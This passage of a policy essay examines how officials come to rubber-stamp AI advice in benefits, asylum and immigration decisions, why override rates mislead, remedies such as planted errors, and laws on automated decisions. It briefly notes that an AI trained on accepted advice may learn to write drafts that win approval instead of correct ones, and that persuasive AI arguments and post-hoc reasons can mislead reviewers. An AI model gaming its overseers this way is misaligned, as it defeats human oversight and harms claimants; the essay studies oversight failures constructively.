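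For some functions, it might be better to skip visible advice. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims a year, the AI alone is right in 90%, and officials who check its answers lower that to 88% by overruling correct ones. At 20 minutes a claim, the checking takes about 20 officials, adds 2,000 wrong decisions a year, and makes claimants wait longer. The hotel reviews show that such a loss is possible, and the two meta-analyses suggest that it is common where AI makes better decisions than people.

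Despite their 2024 results, Vaccaro and colleagues see a case for combining people with AI. They think designers should give each the parts of the task it does better, which would mean changing the official's job before abolishing it. Their averages weight every mistake equally. An official who overrules the AI wrongly on 60 small claims and rightly on 40 evictions has lowered the office's accuracy but may still have done more good than harm. The law may also entitle a person to have a human consider her case, however accurate the software is.

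The argument for skipping the advisory stage also assumes that the AI is better, which has to be established first. A shadow run can do that without officials approving the AI's answers, if the office can reliably tell which answers are right. For a pension's start date, the office can compare the software's answers with verified birth records. The Home Office can't do the same for asylum, because its own checkers and the inspector disagree about how many current decisions are sound.

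## How officials come to rubber-stamp AI advice

An advisory stage protects people only if officials judge the advice. Officials rubber-stamp when they approve AI recommendations without judging them, and this can gradually become routine in an office without anyone deciding to stop checking.

Suppose an AI recommends outcomes for 10,000 benefit claims and gets 5% of them wrong. Officials who review every claim and catch 30% of the errors leave 350 wrong decisions. If they review only one claim in ten and catch errors at the same rate, they leave 485. Even a flawless review of that tenth would leave 450, so spot checks correct few errors directly. They are useful mainly for estimating how often the AI is wrong and for finding faults that engineers can fix for all claims.

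Reviewing everything is better, but how much better depends on the share of errors that officials catch. Several pressures push that share down.

### From checking to approving

Pressure to rubber-stamp can start with the caseload. Suppose a caseworker has 450 minutes a day and needs 75 minutes to decide a claim alone, so she decides six. Carefully checking an AI draft takes her 25 minutes, so with drafts she can decide 18. Some of her colleagues skim the drafts in 15 minutes and decide 30. If their manager sets a target of 30 based on those figures, the careful caseworker falls 12 claims behind every day unless she skims too.

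Understaffed offices will find it hard to set a lower target. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) describes American state and local agencies that had twice as many vacancies as hires in November 2023. Idaho's head of human resources was looking for ways to enrol people in benefits with fewer employees, and expected to turn to technology. An agency that buys AI to make up for missing staff has already committed the time it hopes to save. The saving may also be smaller than it expected. In a survey that Shorey cites, which came from the freelancing platform Upwork and was not about government, more than 75% of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way.

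*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of decisions made with faulty algorithmic scores, reviews research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may both increase over-reliance on automated advice. Officials deciding benefit and asylum cases often face both.

Rejecting advice can also take more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office has a tool that recommends which immigration cases officials should act on. According to documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officials must give written reasons when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. An official with a long queue doesn't have time to write those reasons.

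Blame also pushes officials toward accepting the advice. An official who accepts bad advice made the same mistake as the system her department bought, while one who rejects good advice made the mistake alone. Suppose a wrong rejection causes her four times as much trouble as a wrong acceptance. To keep trouble to a minimum, she should reject a recommendation only when she is more than 80% sure it is wrong. If both mistakes caused equal trouble, the threshold would be 50%.

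*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes an older bargain that makes rubber-stamping worse. Civil servants give up some freedom to act on their own convictions, and in return they carry little or no blame for decisions that comply with the organisation's rules. Once the AI's recommendation becomes the expected answer, following it looks like compliance. Schmitz and Bryson call arrangements in which responsibility is lost this way "ethics sinks". They argue that ethics sinks result from how people design the institution and the technology, so a better design can avoid them.

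Caseworkers also become less attentive as errors become rare. A caseworker who reviews 18 claims a day meets nearly one error a day if the error rate is 5%. If the supplier cuts the rate to 0.5%, she meets one every 11 working days, and if she catches 30% of them, she finds one every 37 working days. Checking then feels pointless, although each error harms the claimant as much as before.

A more accurate AI can lead to more wrong decisions if officials check its advice less carefully. If an AI gets 5% of 10,000 claims wrong and officials catch 60% of the errors, 200 wrong decisions remain. If a new version gets only 3% wrong but officials catch only 20% of the errors, 240 remain.

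Finally, officials lose the practice they need to judge AI advice. To notice that a draft is wrong, a caseworker needs some idea of what she would have decided herself. Losing this skill therefore weakens supervision while the AI is still running, and also makes it hard to take work back from AI. If an office replaces a fifth of its caseworkers each year, then three years after it introduces AI, about half of them will never have decided a claim without it.

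These pressures reinforce each other. When officials check the AI's advice less, they reject less of it, and managers can take the drop in rejections as proof that the AI is reliable and that they can raise the target.

### Formal and real authority

Officials can come to rubber-stamp AI advice without being careless. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows why a sensible superior may approve whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board, but the executives often control what the board does.

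In their theory, a superior and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects, and neither knows at first what each project would bring. The subordinate finds out with probability e. The superior can also find out, with probability E, but a higher E costs her more effort. If she finds out, she chooses her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far his interests match hers. She approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could give her something worse. If g(E) is the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is:

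E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − g(E)

She does best when one more unit of effort costs exactly what it brings her:

(1 − αe) × B = g′(E)

The left side shrinks as e and α grow, so she investigates less when the subordinate is better informed or when she can trust him more. If the cost of effort is B × E²/2, the condition simplifies to E = 1 − αe.

Suppose an official has a weak AI adviser, with e and α both at 0.5. She investigates enough to know the answer herself in 75% of cases, and the adviser effectively decides 12.5%. If the office gets a stronger adviser, with e at 0.95 and α at 0.9, she knows the answer herself in 14.5% of cases and the adviser effectively decides 81%. If she must supervise ten such advisers with the same total capacity for effort, she knows the answer in about 1.5% of cases and the advisers effectively decide 94%, although her formal authority has not changed.

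The official is also better off with the strong adviser, which suggests that rubber-stamping is not always a failure. If the AI is usually right, approving most of its advice unread may be a good use of her time.

But the argument assumes that she knows α. A benefits official can find out how well the AI's advice matches the law only by checking it. The more she trusts the system, the less she checks, and the less likely she is to discover that her trust is misplaced. A supplier's update can lower α overnight without changing anything she sees.

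Aghion and Tirole also find an advantage in weak supervision. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so a boss with too much to supervise encourages initiative. They even conclude that the best organisation always gives superiors more than they can comfortably supervise. With AI, overloaded officials still lose control, but the benefit disappears because software doesn't work less hard when officials are likely to overrule it.

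Urgency has a similar effect. When a superior can start investigating only after she receives a proposal, a short deadline leads to a cursory look. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside examiners who first see a doctoral thesis when it is finished and usually have to accept it. An official who first sees an immigration case on the day she must decide it, with a completed draft attached, is in much the same position.

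Their theory also suggests how an official can use her authority even if she cannot judge the whole case. She can refuse to sign until the adviser gives her verifiable facts that rule out the worst outcomes. Aghion and Tirole call such facts hard information, as opposed to soft information, which she can only take on trust. Because the asylum summaries in the Home Office pilot lacked references to the transcript, they gave caseworkers only soft information. An official asked to approve ending a disabled person's benefit might demand the page of the medical report that shows the recovery.

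### When people follow advice and when they don't

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews many studies in which people, including experts, made such mistakes. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

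Yet American judges often reject the advice of software that estimates whether a defendant is likely to reoffend or miss a court date. According to the studies that Green reviews, they frequently detain people whom the software recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green concludes that people are bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, so they accept and reject it in the wrong cases.

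*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested in the Netherlands whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 people received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm. This doesn't show that people judge algorithms well, since they may defer too much to both.

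The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In their third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither pattern. But it took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

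Because of selective adherence, an average overturn rate can hide the problem. Suppose an AI recommends refusing 10,000 claims, 8,000 from majority applicants and 2,000 from minority applicants. If officials overturn 10% of the refusals for the majority and 2% for the minority, they overturn 8.4% overall. That looks like healthy scrutiny, even though officials overturn refusals only a fifth as often for minority applicants.

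The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault gave some children the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though rejecting a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. Unlike someone approving a finished draft, they could check the score against the report itself and other records. This suggests that independent information matters at least as much as how easy it is to reject a recommendation.

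Most of this evidence is about scores, but a language model can also argue for its recommendation. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading a caseworker who is reviewing a file is different from persuading someone to donate, but a skilled argument for a wrong answer is still harder to reject than a wrong number, particularly if the official has little time to look for what the argument leaves out.

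The reasons given for an AI system's advice may not reflect how it reached that advice. Rystrøm and colleagues question the value of a right to an explanation when the available explanations are only approximations that a person or software constructs afterward. An official can therefore find the stated reasons convincing without having assessed how the system reached its answer.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

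The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that officials reject or change. One of the best-known low rates comes from Poland's employment offices, where, from 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change someone's group, but reportedly did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

Critics took this as evidence that the clerks were rubber-stamping. They may well have been right, but the figure alone doesn't prove it, because officials who check everything also reject very little if the advice is nearly always correct. In the next table, three offices each decide 10,000 claims and override the AI 150 times. Every claim has only two possible answers.

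| Office | AI errors | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| B | 500 | 150 | 150 | 350 |
| C | 500 | 150 | 0 | 650 |

Officials at Offices A, B and C all override 1.5% of the AI's decisions. Those at Office A supervise the AI perfectly, those at Office B miss most of its errors, and those at Office C make its decisions worse.

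Even a falling refusal rate is ambiguous. Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often superiors overrule subordinates can mislead, because a subordinate who knows that his favourite proposal will be rejected doesn't make it. The forum post *rubber stamp errors* distinguishes a powerless rubber stamp, where the proposer actually decides, from a powerful one, where the possibility of refusal keeps proposals in line with the approver's wishes. Approvers almost never refuse in either case.

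If a supplier trains an AI on the advice that officials accepted, the AI can learn to give advice they will accept, just as fear of refusal can lead a human adviser to do. The override rate then falls, either because officials check carefully and the AI learns to give better advice, or because they mostly look for fluent drafts with a familiar structure and it learns to write those.

Testing staff on claims with known answers can show how the offices differ. Experienced officials could establish the right answers to 200 old claims, and each office could then mix those claims into its ordinary work with wrong advice attached. Office A's staff would catch nearly all of the errors, Office B's about 60, and Office C's none. Chance has little effect with this many claims. Officials who catch 30% of errors on average would usually catch between 47 and 73 of the 200. Each office should also include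 old claims with correct advice, because an official who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

This method seems to fail where even experts disagree about the right answer, as they often do on asylum. But the office can still plant an indisputable mistake, such as leaving an arrest out of a summary, and see whether a caseworker who has the transcript notices. This would test whether she checks the facts, but not whether she judges the claim well.

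### What the law counts as human involvement

European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. Because of the word "solely", offices are tempted to add an official's signature, since anyone who signs a decision has taken part in it on paper.

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, including 23 proposed or adopted laws. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some say that officials must keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human oversight. None of the strictest policies defines the term, but they usually say that the official must be able to override the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information herself. Green objects that officials usually already have the power to override but use it badly, and that the other two conditions are very hard to meet.

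The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced this problem in 2016. Eric Loomis had challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that if a score may only support decisions that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it.

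In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank decides whether to lend. Otherwise, it reasoned, the law would leave a gap, because the bank wouldn't have the information to explain the score.

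Under the ruling, whether a human made a decision depends on what happens in practice. Suppose one government agency sends fraud scores to another, and officials there stop almost every payment with a high score. Even if the officials sign each decision, the agency that calculates the scores may have already made it.

The SCHUFA test also doesn't depend on accuracy. Even if a bank draws strongly on a score because it is excellent, the person still has the protections that apply to automated decisions. To show that its officials decide, an office would need evidence that they form their own view, such as how often they catch planted errors, rather than evidence that the AI is usually right.

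Britain rewrote its rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so that a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to predict or assess a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

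The Act gives organisations more freedom to automate significant decisions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let her make her case and contest the result, and provide human intervention if she wants it. If an office wrongly treats its signatures as meaningful human involvement, claimants lose these safeguards. Even when the safeguards apply, Green notes, a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm, and who may not know about the right or have the means to use it.

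### Remedies and their evidence

The easiest remedies for rubber-stamping have the weakest evidence behind them. According to research that Green cites, automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output. Explanations don't reliably help either, and they can make people trust wrong recommendations more. In one experiment, making an algorithm more transparent reduced people's ability to detect and correct its errors. Unlike an explanation, a reference to the source lets an official check it for herself.

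Requiring officials to disagree with AI more often would do harm. Under guidance from European and British regulators, decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. An office might respond by setting a quota for overrides. Suppose the AI gets 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no claims wrong, and officials must override 1,000. Even if they catch all 500 errors, they also overturn 500 correct recommendations, leaving as many wrong decisions as the AI alone. If they catch only 150 errors, they overturn 850 correct recommendations and leave 1,200 wrong decisions. *rubber stamp errors* calls this habit of treating a proposal as suspect merely because somebody else made it "reflexive contrarianism."

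Having officials judge a case before they see the advice is more promising. Green reports that in simulated cases, risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, without realising it. An official who judges the case first has at least formed a view that the score couldn't influence. This evidence supports the approach only indirectly, since she may still drop her view as soon as the advice appears, particularly if rejecting advice brings blame.

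The main drawback is the extra time. If deciding a claim from scratch takes 50 minutes longer than checking a draft, doing it for a random tenth of 10,000 claims takes about 830 extra hours a year, or half a full-time caseworker. In return, the office gets a record of each time an official changed her mind after seeing the advice, and experienced colleagues can examine which answer was right. If the first answer was right more than half the time, the advice is making decisions worse.

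The Home Office's immigration tool asks officials for reasons only when they reject its advice. Asking for reasons when they accept it too would remove this imbalance, though the evidence that this would reduce rubber-stamping is indirect. Research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions. But officials won't feel that pressure if nobody reads their reasons. At two minutes each, reasons for 10,000 acceptances would take about 330 hours to write, and officials in a hurry will paste the same sentence or let the AI write one.

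An office could ask less of its officials and get more careful review by picking one acceptance in ten at random. The official would name a fact in the file that supports the outcome and doesn't appear in the draft, and a colleague would check it. This would take about 33 hours of writing, plus the colleague's time. Officials wouldn't know which cases the office would pick until after they had decided, so they would have a reason to open every file.

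Planted errors can keep officials alert as well as measure how alert they are. In airport security, for example, software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. In an office where the AI gets 0.5% of claims wrong, adding wrong advice to another 2% would make errors five times as common. Officials who expect errors have more reason to look for them, so their results on planted errors may overstate how well they would do without them. If an official approves a planted error, the office must cancel it before it reaches the claimant. Staff may also resent the practice if managers use it mainly to punish them.

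Limiting caseloads reduces the pressure that makes the other pressures worse. Both the findings on time pressure and Aghion and Tirole's account of overloaded superiors support such a limit. An office can plant errors to measure how many its officials catch, which can help it set the limit. Suppose officials catch 30% of errors when they spend 10 minutes on each claim, and 60% when they spend 20. With a 5% error rate, the extra 10 minutes on each of 10,000 claims prevents 150 wrong decisions and takes about 1,670 hours. At £30 an hour, that is about £330 for each wrong decision avoided, which is good value if a wrong refusal costs a claimant £2,000. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5% and the catch rates stay the same, the cost rises to about £3,300, and the office may do better to spend the money on faster appeals.

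Having caseworkers decide some cases without AI helps an office keep the ability to take work back, and it also preserves the judgement they need for supervision. Giving those cases to a separate team does little for supervision. The caseworkers who approve AI drafts should take turns deciding cases without AI advice, so that each still knows what a complete file looks like and how long a proper decision takes.

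These remedies all leave the burden on the officials who sign, but Green thinks it belongs higher up. He argues that human oversight lets an agency's leaders adopt a flawed system and then blame the relatively powerless staff who operate it. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval. If people must constantly override an algorithm because nobody trusts it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

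His proposal rightly puts the duty to produce evidence on the people who choose the system. But the argument about constant overrides goes too far. The Allegheny staff could correct scores because they had information the software lacked, and an agency may reasonably use a fallible system when its officials have such information and time to apply it. Officials also make errors without AI advice, so an agency should compare their decisions with the advice to their decisions without it, not to perfect decisions.

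If these tests show that officials miss most planted errors, even with lighter caseloads and a chance to read the file before seeing the AI's advice, the agency should stop counting their signatures as a safeguard. It can stop using the AI for that function, or accept that the AI is making the decisions and pay for the notices, reviews and appeals that automated decisions require.

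## Letting AI decide individual cases under existing rules

An agency that accepts that AI is making its decisions must choose which parts of a case the AI handles. An office usually processes a benefit claim, permit application or fine in five steps: it takes in the case, establishes the facts, applies the rule, notifies the person and hears any appeal. AI can do some of the work at every step, but an early mistake usually carries through to the end. If each of the first four steps goes right 97% of the time, and mistakes are independent, only about 89% of cases get through all four without one.

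### From application to appeal

When people apply, software can explain which form to use, translate it and point out a missing document. In September 2026 the lower house of Austria's parliament voted to let chatbots help people file applications. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the same law allows "no-stop" procedures, in which the state pays a benefit without an application because it already holds the facts, as it does with family allowance.

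Mistakes at intake are hard to see because a person who fails there often never becomes a case. Shorey's report for the Roosevelt Institute notes that at least 25 American state unemployment agencies check applicants' identity with facial recognition, which is less accurate for some groups than for others. Translation errors matter too, since an applicant who was "laid off" may qualify for unemployment benefits when one who was "fired" does not. If translation software confuses the two, an official who doesn't speak the applicant's language won't notice.

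German lawyers distinguish partial from full automation by who establishes the facts. *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* (Ludwigs and Velling, 2023) describes partial automation as an official gathering the facts and a machine applying the rule to them. Under full automation, the software also collects, evaluates and verifies the facts. It can do this well where a reliable register exists, such as a register of births. It does badly when two records disagree, because a gap between a claimant's report and an employer's payroll may mean fraud, a late payment or a misspelt name. New Hampshire has been exploring a chatbot that would question both sides of a disputed unemployment claim and summarise the evidence for a human reviewer, who would still choose between the two accounts.

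Applying the rule is the easiest step to delegate when the rule is simple, but a fault in the code then affects everybody. Idaho and Arkansas used algorithms to calculate how many hours of home care disabled people could receive, and both states cut people's hours drastically without explanation. Idaho had written its own software, yet at first refused to explain it, calling it a trade secret. Courts eventually ruled both programmes illegal.

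A notice tells the person what the office decided and how to object. Software can write one in seconds, but the notice may give no usable reasons. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that accurate decisions still look arbitrary to people who cannot follow the reasons for them. Where an office can't explain every output, he recommends that it publish the principles the system follows, send a short letter in plain language when much is at stake, and offer a predictable way to have the decision reviewed.

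Appeals should be the last step to delegate, because they have to catch errors made in the other four. Nevada, which had a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals, was developing a tool to write them up. The tool would summarise the evidence and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and a human would accept or override the recommendation. Its developers planned to train it on earlier cases, which could lead it to repeat the mistakes that people were appealing against.

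Austria would instead make it very easy to have a person decide. Anyone who receives an automated decision can object within two weeks without having to give reasons. The objection cancels the decision retroactively, and a person decides the case again. Suppose automation saves half an hour on each of 100,000 decisions, and each objection takes an official an hour. If 5% of people object, the office uses 5,000 of the 50,000 hours it saved. Half of them would have to object to cancel out the saving, so the office can offer a generous right to object. The right doesn't help people who fail to notice a mistake in time. If 2,000 of the decisions are wrong and a quarter of the people affected object, 1,500 wrong decisions stand.

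### Why bound decisions usually come first

A bound decision has a right answer once the facts are known, so an office can test software on old cases and count the mistakes. Such testing is much less useful for discretionary decisions, where two good officials may reach different results. The German parliament's finance committee gave a more principled reason for distinguishing the two when it proposed a rule on full automation in 2016. It held that exercising discretion requires an act of human will, as does assessing an individual situation.

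Critics answer that many discretionary cases are routine, so software could decide those and pass the unusual ones to an official. A city that allots stalls at a weekly market, for example, may treat nearly every application alike. But recognising an unusual case is a large part of the judgement. If 2% of 50,000 cases are unusual and the software spots 80% of them, the other 200 people get the standard answer, even though the law allowed discretion for cases like theirs.

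Bound decisions are not easy for officials either. Pahlka (2024), in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, told the US Senate that one in six decisions on eligibility for food aid was substantively wrong, or 44% including procedural errors. Software could reduce errors caused by arithmetic or a misread rule, but not those caused by missing documents.

The number of rules is part of the problem. Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, worked on California's unemployment insurance during the pandemic and found close to 10,000 pages of regulations. One claims processor called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. She thinks letting AI handle this complexity is tempting but dangerous, because nobody would then need to reduce it. She would rather use AI to suggest simpler rules for legislators to adopt. A government that followed her advice would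 simplify a benefit before automating it, so officials could still understand what the software does.

A decision's stakes also don't depend on whether it is bound. Refusing a pension over a date of birth is a bound decision, but it matters far more to most applicants than the discretionary allotment of a market stall. Delegating bound decisions first makes sense because their errors are easier to find, but governments still need to consider how much harm those errors do.

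### Laws that set the order

Several laws now write some version of this order down.

| Rule | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act | 1 January 2017 | Full automation only for bound decisions, and only where another legal provision allows it |
| EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects need a contract, explicit consent or a law with safeguards |
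| Finland, chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act | 1 May 2023 | Automation only where no case-by-case judgement remains |
| US, federal memorandum M-25-21 | April 2025, with a year to comply | Minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI |
| Austria, section 18a of the General Administrative Procedure Act | On promulgation (lower house vote 23 September 2026) | Written decisions without human approval |
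| EU, AI Act duties for high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Risk management, logs, human oversight |

Article 22 does not distinguish between bound and discretionary decisions. For a government, it means in practice that a legislature must authorise the automation and provide safeguards.

Germany's section 35a also limits full automation to bound decisions, which leave the authority no discretion. Ludwigs and Velling explain that it leaves the choice of procedures to lawmakers because programmers must build every later change in the law into the software, which can take a long time. The legislature should therefore choose where it is willing to wait. One procedure that lawmakers have opened to automation is billing households for public broadcasting. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets broadcasters issue fee notices by fully automated means, as long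 as no discretion is involved. Tax and social law are looser and let the authority itself decide whether to automate, as Guckelberger (2024) points out in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*.

Under Finlex's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), a Finnish authority may automate a decision that requires judgement if an official has already made that judgement. The software must follow processing rules that the authority has drawn up in advance, which suits hand-coded systems much better than language models. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says it uses no learning AI in its automated decisions. Every notice must state that the decision was automated and where to find the authority's decision to use automation. An authority may never decide a request for review automatically.

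Legislators elsewhere have begun to drop the limit to bound decisions. Austria's new law also covers cases that involve discretion, according to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, which relays a report by the news site heise. The minister responsible gave modest examples, such as fee notices and general subsidies. *Bei Österreichs Behörden sind künftig Anträge per KI-Tool möglich* (2026) reports that the authority must be able to intervene, run test phases and keep checking that the decisions are lawful. Opposition politicians objected that the authorities, not parliament, will choose where to automate, and that the law treats generative AI like any other automation. The day after the vote, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the upper house still had to agree, which observers considered a formality.

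Bavaria's parliament has also allowed AI to make discretionary decisions, in principle in all administrative procedures. The minister in charge named subsidies, public contracts, admission to markets and simple building permits as sensible starting points, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. A Social Democrat predicted a flood of lawsuits that would only move the bureaucracy into the courts. The minister replied that human officials also make decisions that fail in court. That is true, but an official who has to defend a decision can at least explain which factors she considered.

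Germany's interior ministry has drafted a similar change to federal law. The draft would let each authority decide whether to automate, without a special legal provision for each use, according to Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten*. Officials would still decide complex cases that require weighing several interests, cases that touch heavily on fundamental rights, and cases where the applicant gives good reasons for a closer look. The ministry expects to save €226 million a year at first. The cabinet was due to adopt the draft on 2 December 2026, but *Bürokratieabbau* reports that adoption was then expected a week later.

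These reforms move the test from the rule to the individual case. Under section 35a, a lawyer can decide once whether a procedure qualifies for full automation. Under the draft, every case has to be checked to see whether it is exceptional, and in a fully automated procedure the software has to do the checking.

The American rules instead depend on the impact of the decisions. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, replacing a stricter-sounding one from 2024. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, or stop using the system. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance and decide who gets food aid.

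The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits as high-risk. The Act's requirements for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The American and European definitions of AI both exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so neither would cover Robodebt's averaging formula, though the German, Austrian and Finnish laws would.

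### Approving automatically and refusing by hand

An office can also let software approve applications on its own but send every possible refusal to an official. Applicants are then no worse off than they would be without the software, and the office clears much of its queue. Ludwigs and Velling report that German authorities commonly pass refusals of favourable decisions to officials. Finnish law makes the same distinction in its safeguards, since an automated decision must come with a free review unless it grants what the person asked for and affects no one else. Finland still allows automated refusals. Finnish Customs accepts and rejects some requests automatically, but it never automates sanctions.

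The condition about other people matters because approving one person's application can harm someone else, as when a building permit takes away a neighbour's light. Approvals can also hurt the person who receives them. If software wrongly grants a benefit and the office notices a year later, the claimant owes a year's money she has already spent. Austria gives an authority two months to cancel or change an automated decision, while protecting rights people have acquired as far as possible. One opposition politician called this bad for legal certainty, though a claimant would be even less certain of keeping the money without some limit.

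The US Social Security Administration runs a milder version for disability claims. An algorithm picks out claims that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available, and officials review those first. Shorey reports that experts regard the programme as one of the most successful uses of AI in American government. But it favours common conditions, and claims with more complex diagnoses, such as mental illness, stay in the ordinary queue.

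Canada's immigration department has gone further since 2018, beginning with online visitor visa applications from China and India. Its software picks out routine applications and approves the applicant's eligibility, while an officer still checks for other grounds for refusal, such as security. Officers decide the remaining applications, and the software can't refuse anyone. The department has said it assesses routine files 87% faster.

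Officers may judge the applicants whom software doesn't approve more harshly than before. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 applicants qualify, and officers working alone wrongly refuse 400 of them, including 300 of the 2,000 qualified applicants with unusual files. Software then correctly approves the other 6,000, which prevents 100 wrong refusals. Only half of the 4,000 files left for officers deserve approval, compared with four in five before. If this makes officers stricter, so that they wrongly refuse 20% of the qualified applicants with unusual files instead of 15%, wrong refusals return to 400. At 25% there are 500, all of them among applicants with unusual files.

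An officer has little reason to be more suspicious of a file because the software did not approve it, since she can usually see the software's reason for herself. If she holds against an applicant both that he has never travelled abroad and that the software did not approve him, she may be counting the same fact twice. The software may also repeat old prejudices. If officers used to refuse most applicants from one region, software that learned from their decisions will rarely classify an applicant from there as routine.

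An office can reduce the effect by adding some files that the software would have approved to the officers' pile, unmarked. Finnish Customs already sends officials some cases that suit automation, partly at random, to check quality. With these files mixed in, being in the pile counts less against an applicant, and the office can see whether officers have become stricter with people who plainly qualify. To check the same for unusual applicants, the office also needs to know how often officers refused such people before the software arrived, so it has to sort a sample of old cases before it starts.

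Germany's draft law includes one-sided automation that needs no software. A permit would count as granted if the authority had not decided within three months of receiving complete documents. An office that can't keep up would therefore have a strong reason to buy software that at least finds the applications it should refuse.

### Dutch clerks, Michigan and Indiana

Governments were automating individual decisions long before anyone wrote these laws. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis traced the process in Dutch student grants and traffic fines in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), which Roehl cites. At first, clerks met applicants and had some freedom in deciding. Later, they filled in screens that guided them through the decision, and the software determined most of the result. Eventually, computers handled ordinary cases from start to finish. The remaining staff built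 and maintained the systems, answered questions from the public and dealt with objections, so the designers now had the most influence over an applicant's case, although they never saw it. Much of this worked well because the rules were simple and the state already held the data.

Michigan also automated a much harder decision, whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, software called MiDAS decided this without any official. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated discrepancies as suspicious. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as an admission. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

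When Michigan reviewed 22,427 of these decisions, it found that 20,965 (93%) were wrong. Among cases in which an employee had played some part, 44% were wrong, which is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. The agency had reportedly cut about 400 jobs, around a third of its staff, as it introduced the software, so fewer people were left to answer calls and correct errors. Michigan later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

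Fraud requires intent, and two mismatched numbers can't prove intent. Michigan therefore automated a judgement as if it were a calculation, which Germany's section 35a and Finland's chapter 8b would both have ruled out. It also automated only the decisions that harm people. A system limited to closing suspicious cases that had an innocent explanation could have used the same records with far less danger.

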